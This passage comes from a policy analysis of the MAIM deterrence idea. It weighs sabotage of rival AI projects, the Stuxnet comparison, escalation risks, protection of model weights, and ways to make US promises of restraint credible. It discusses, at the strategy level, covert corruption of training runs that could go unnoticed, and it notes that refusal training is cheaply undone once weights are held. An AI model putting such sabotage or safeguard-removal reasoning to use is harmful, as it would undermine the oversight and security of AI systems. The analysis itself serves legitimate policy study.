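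MIRI would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a frontier model. Other states could monitor these activities more easily, but enforcing this line would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

MIRI expects sabotage to slow an AI project rather than stop it, because the company can return to an earlier checkpoint, rebuild a damaged site or move the work elsewhere. In the tabletop exercises its team has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. The team had not yet seen cyber attacks, or even physical strikes, halt AI development in an exercise, though it acknowledges that the sample is small.

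Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, who wrote an earlier RAND critique of MAIM, add that a state may have nothing to lose by continuing its AI project. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and building it costs 10. If sabotage does no harm beyond ending the project, the state will continue unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 90% chance of success. If the rival would also do 100 in damage elsewhere whenever it stopped the project, that threshold falls to 45%. MIRI points out that this extra harm turns deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment and brings a much greater risk of war.

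Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. In the example, raising the project's cost from 10 to 40 would reduce the chance of successful sabotage needed to deter the rival from 90% to 60%. However, if the rival spent the money well, sabotage would also be less likely to succeed.

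### What Stuxnet suggests about delay

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of an AI project to Stuxnet. The virus made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges, which is consistent with MIRI's figure of 11%.

Estimates of the delay vary widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put it at 18 months to two years, but some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the evidence of serious damage to the programme was inconclusive, and that the attack might even have helped Iran. Natanz produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, despite the broken machines.

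The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. If Iran took six months to replace 1,000 of its 9,000 centrifuges, it lost only 6,000 machine-months, or about 20 days of the plant's capacity. A delay of 18 months is plausible only if the attack also stopped Iran from expanding the plant. Nobody knows how fast the plant would otherwise have expanded, because its centrifuges often broke anyway and sanctions made parts harder to obtain. The officials who gave the longer estimate also had reason to view the operation favorably.

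Destroying 11% of the chips in a training cluster might do even less harm. If the rest kept working at full speed, a 90-day run would take about 11 days longer. But the chips in a training run depend on each other more than centrifuges do, so a saboteur who repeatedly stalled the whole cluster could cause a longer delay with less physical damage.

Subtly corrupting a training run could set a project back even further. If engineers discovered on day 60 that someone had been corrupting the run since the first day, they might have to start again. Hendrycks and colleagues think such sabotage could go unnoticed because training results are hard to predict even without it. MIRI thinks engineers would probably notice sooner because they track a model's performance closely. Stuxnet is some evidence that sabotage can go unnoticed, since the Iranians blamed the damage on other causes for more than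 a year.

The value of a delay depends on what the saboteur wants. A three-month delay would halve a six-month lead, which might satisfy a state that only wanted to catch up. A state that wanted to prevent superintelligence altogether would have to keep attacking. A year's work would take just over 13 months if sabotage destroyed a tenth of the project's progress, and two years if it destroyed half. To keep the project from ever finishing, sabotage would have to destroy progress as fast as the project made it, which would be hard to keep secret.

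### Whether the threat would lead to war

Rehman and his co-authors call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat is self-defence, not aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is coercing others. They expect more people to accept sabotage as the dangers of superintelligence become clearer, just as people came to accept a form of nuclear deterrence that would have sounded absurd in 1930.

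For now, states regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible. The RAND critique casts doubt on whether either country could even hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

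Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. However, Iran has no nuclear weapons to deter an attack on its facilities, whereas the United States and China both do. The comparison shows that a powerful state may attack a weaker one to prevent a dangerous project, but gives little evidence about whether it would attack an equal.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, needs neither retaliation nor attribution, since sabotage can disable a project even if nobody knows who did it. Such an attack can stop the project, but it can't serve as a warning if the victim blames faulty chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to know that their rivals are ready to sabotage them, but they also value attacks that leave few traces. If states announced a general policy of sabotage but kept each attack secret, a victim could mistake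 an innocent fault for a rival's warning.

An overt attack would send a clearer message but make retaliation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja think an agreed escalation ladder would still be safer than a race in which frightened governments improvised. The ladder might help if both governments accepted it, but a government that had promised to punish any attack on its clusters could hardly accept some attacks as legitimate warnings.

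### The conflict with protection

MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose trying to secure AI companies against the most capable states, the goal of RAND's SL5. They say this would take years, drive away foreign researchers and increase the risk of escalation under MAIM. They would instead protect weights against well-funded terrorists and disloyal insiders, a standard closer to SL3.

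That would leave American weights open to theft by China. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this less dangerous than public release, which would give the weights to terrorists as well. They class theft as covert sabotage on their escalation ladder, and a theft could calm a worried rival by narrowing the gap between the two countries. But it would also give the thief a model it could use to start its own recursion. And if the thief guarded its copy badly, terrorists could steal the weights from there too.

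Not all protection interferes equally with the threat of sabotage.

| Protection | Theft of weights | Covert cyber sabotage | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit on outgoing data | Much harder | About as easy | About as easy |
| Isolated network and vetted staff | Much harder | Much harder | About as easy |
| Training that can continue if one site fails | Often easier | Often less damaging | Less damaging |
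| Underground data centre | About as easy | About as easy | Much harder |

Limiting outgoing data is a partial solution, because it protects the weights without making the cluster much harder to disable. Isolating the network stops thieves, but it also makes the least violent forms of sabotage harder, so a rival determined to stop the project might start with a missile strike. Burying the site would be the most provocative choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary data centre.

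Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that strengthened its defences while refusing inspections and negotiations would reveal its belligerent intentions. The refusal might be evidence of such intentions, but stronger defences alone would not be, because a company that isolates its network to stop thieves looks much the same from abroad as one preparing to dominate the world.

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy of protecting AI projects, concealing their progress and promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. They admit this is risky, but say it isn't obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination between rivals. Most governments would probably find this strategy easier to defend politically than deliberately leaving their most valuable AI projects exposed.

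### Reducing the motive to attack

A state has less reason to sabotage a rival's project if it expects to survive the project's success. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race to AGI goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

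*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr also wants the United States to closely watch AI progress elsewhere and avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards because it requires both countries to stay ready to strike first, while peace in the Cold War depended on neither superpower being able to gain by doing so.

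Relying on resilience is safer if progress is gradual, because neither side has to decide when to attack. If automated AI research suddenly gave one country a huge lead, resilience might not be enough to protect the others. Mazarr accepts that leaders who merely believed in such a leap might act rashly. Hendrycks and Khoja say governments can't base their security on the hope that automated research will fail.

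In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure rivals even if it gained a decisive advantage. It would have to convince them that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival. Patell and Guest note that rivals may be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it, and whether it would use it to trample them. Reassurance could therefore prevent an attack without removing all doubt.

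In the false-alarm example, sabotage had a 40% chance of working and the attacker would lose 100 by attempting it, so it was worthwhile only if the attacker otherwise expected to lose more than 250. Suppose the attacker would lose 1,000 if the United States trampled it. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 90% chance that the United States would then trample its rivals. The attacker's expected loss is 270, so it attacks. If American reassurance reduced the 90% to 60%, the expected loss would fall to 180, and the attacker would hold back.

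### Making promises of restraint believable

The United States would promise restraint while other countries could still hurt it, but would have to keep that promise after becoming much more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A new president, or the experience of having so much power, could also change what the government wanted.

Spending money on gestures of goodwill would do little to reassure rivals. An aggressive government would have at least as much reason to make them as a peaceful one, since it would want to avoid an attack until it was strong enough to dominate everyone. Public promises work somewhat better because breaking them damages a country's reputation, but a country that could overpower all the others might stop caring what they thought.

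Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. AI companies could include respect for other countries' sovereignty in their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. These measures would make aggression slower and more embarrassing, but a determined government could change the rules or retrain the model.

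A more drastic option is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise and attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. To deter a government that valued domination at 500, the chips would have to be worth more than 500 to it. If it had a 50% chance of recovering them by force, they would have to be worth more than 1,000. Patell and Guest doubt that the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

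Developers might also be able to build AI systems that refuse to help one country dominate others. Rivals would need proof that the known systems could not or would not help, and that the United States had no secret ones. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and someone with the weights can cheaply undo much of their refusal training. Checking for secret systems could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Restraint therefore faces much the same monitoring problem as MAIM, but a mistake would be less likely to start a war if nobody had threatened to attack.

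Shared dangers might make governments more willing to allow such checks. Root adds misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to his model of the AI race, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up could be a place to start, although it was not designed to verify promises of restraint.

A mutual promise not to sabotage AI projects would be hard to verify. Chinese hackers have hidden in American infrastructure for years, and American cyber forces operate inside foreign networks as a matter of policy. Each government could promise to remove any access it had to the other's training clusters, but neither could prove that it had removed everything. Each would still need clusters that could recover quickly if the other broke the promise.
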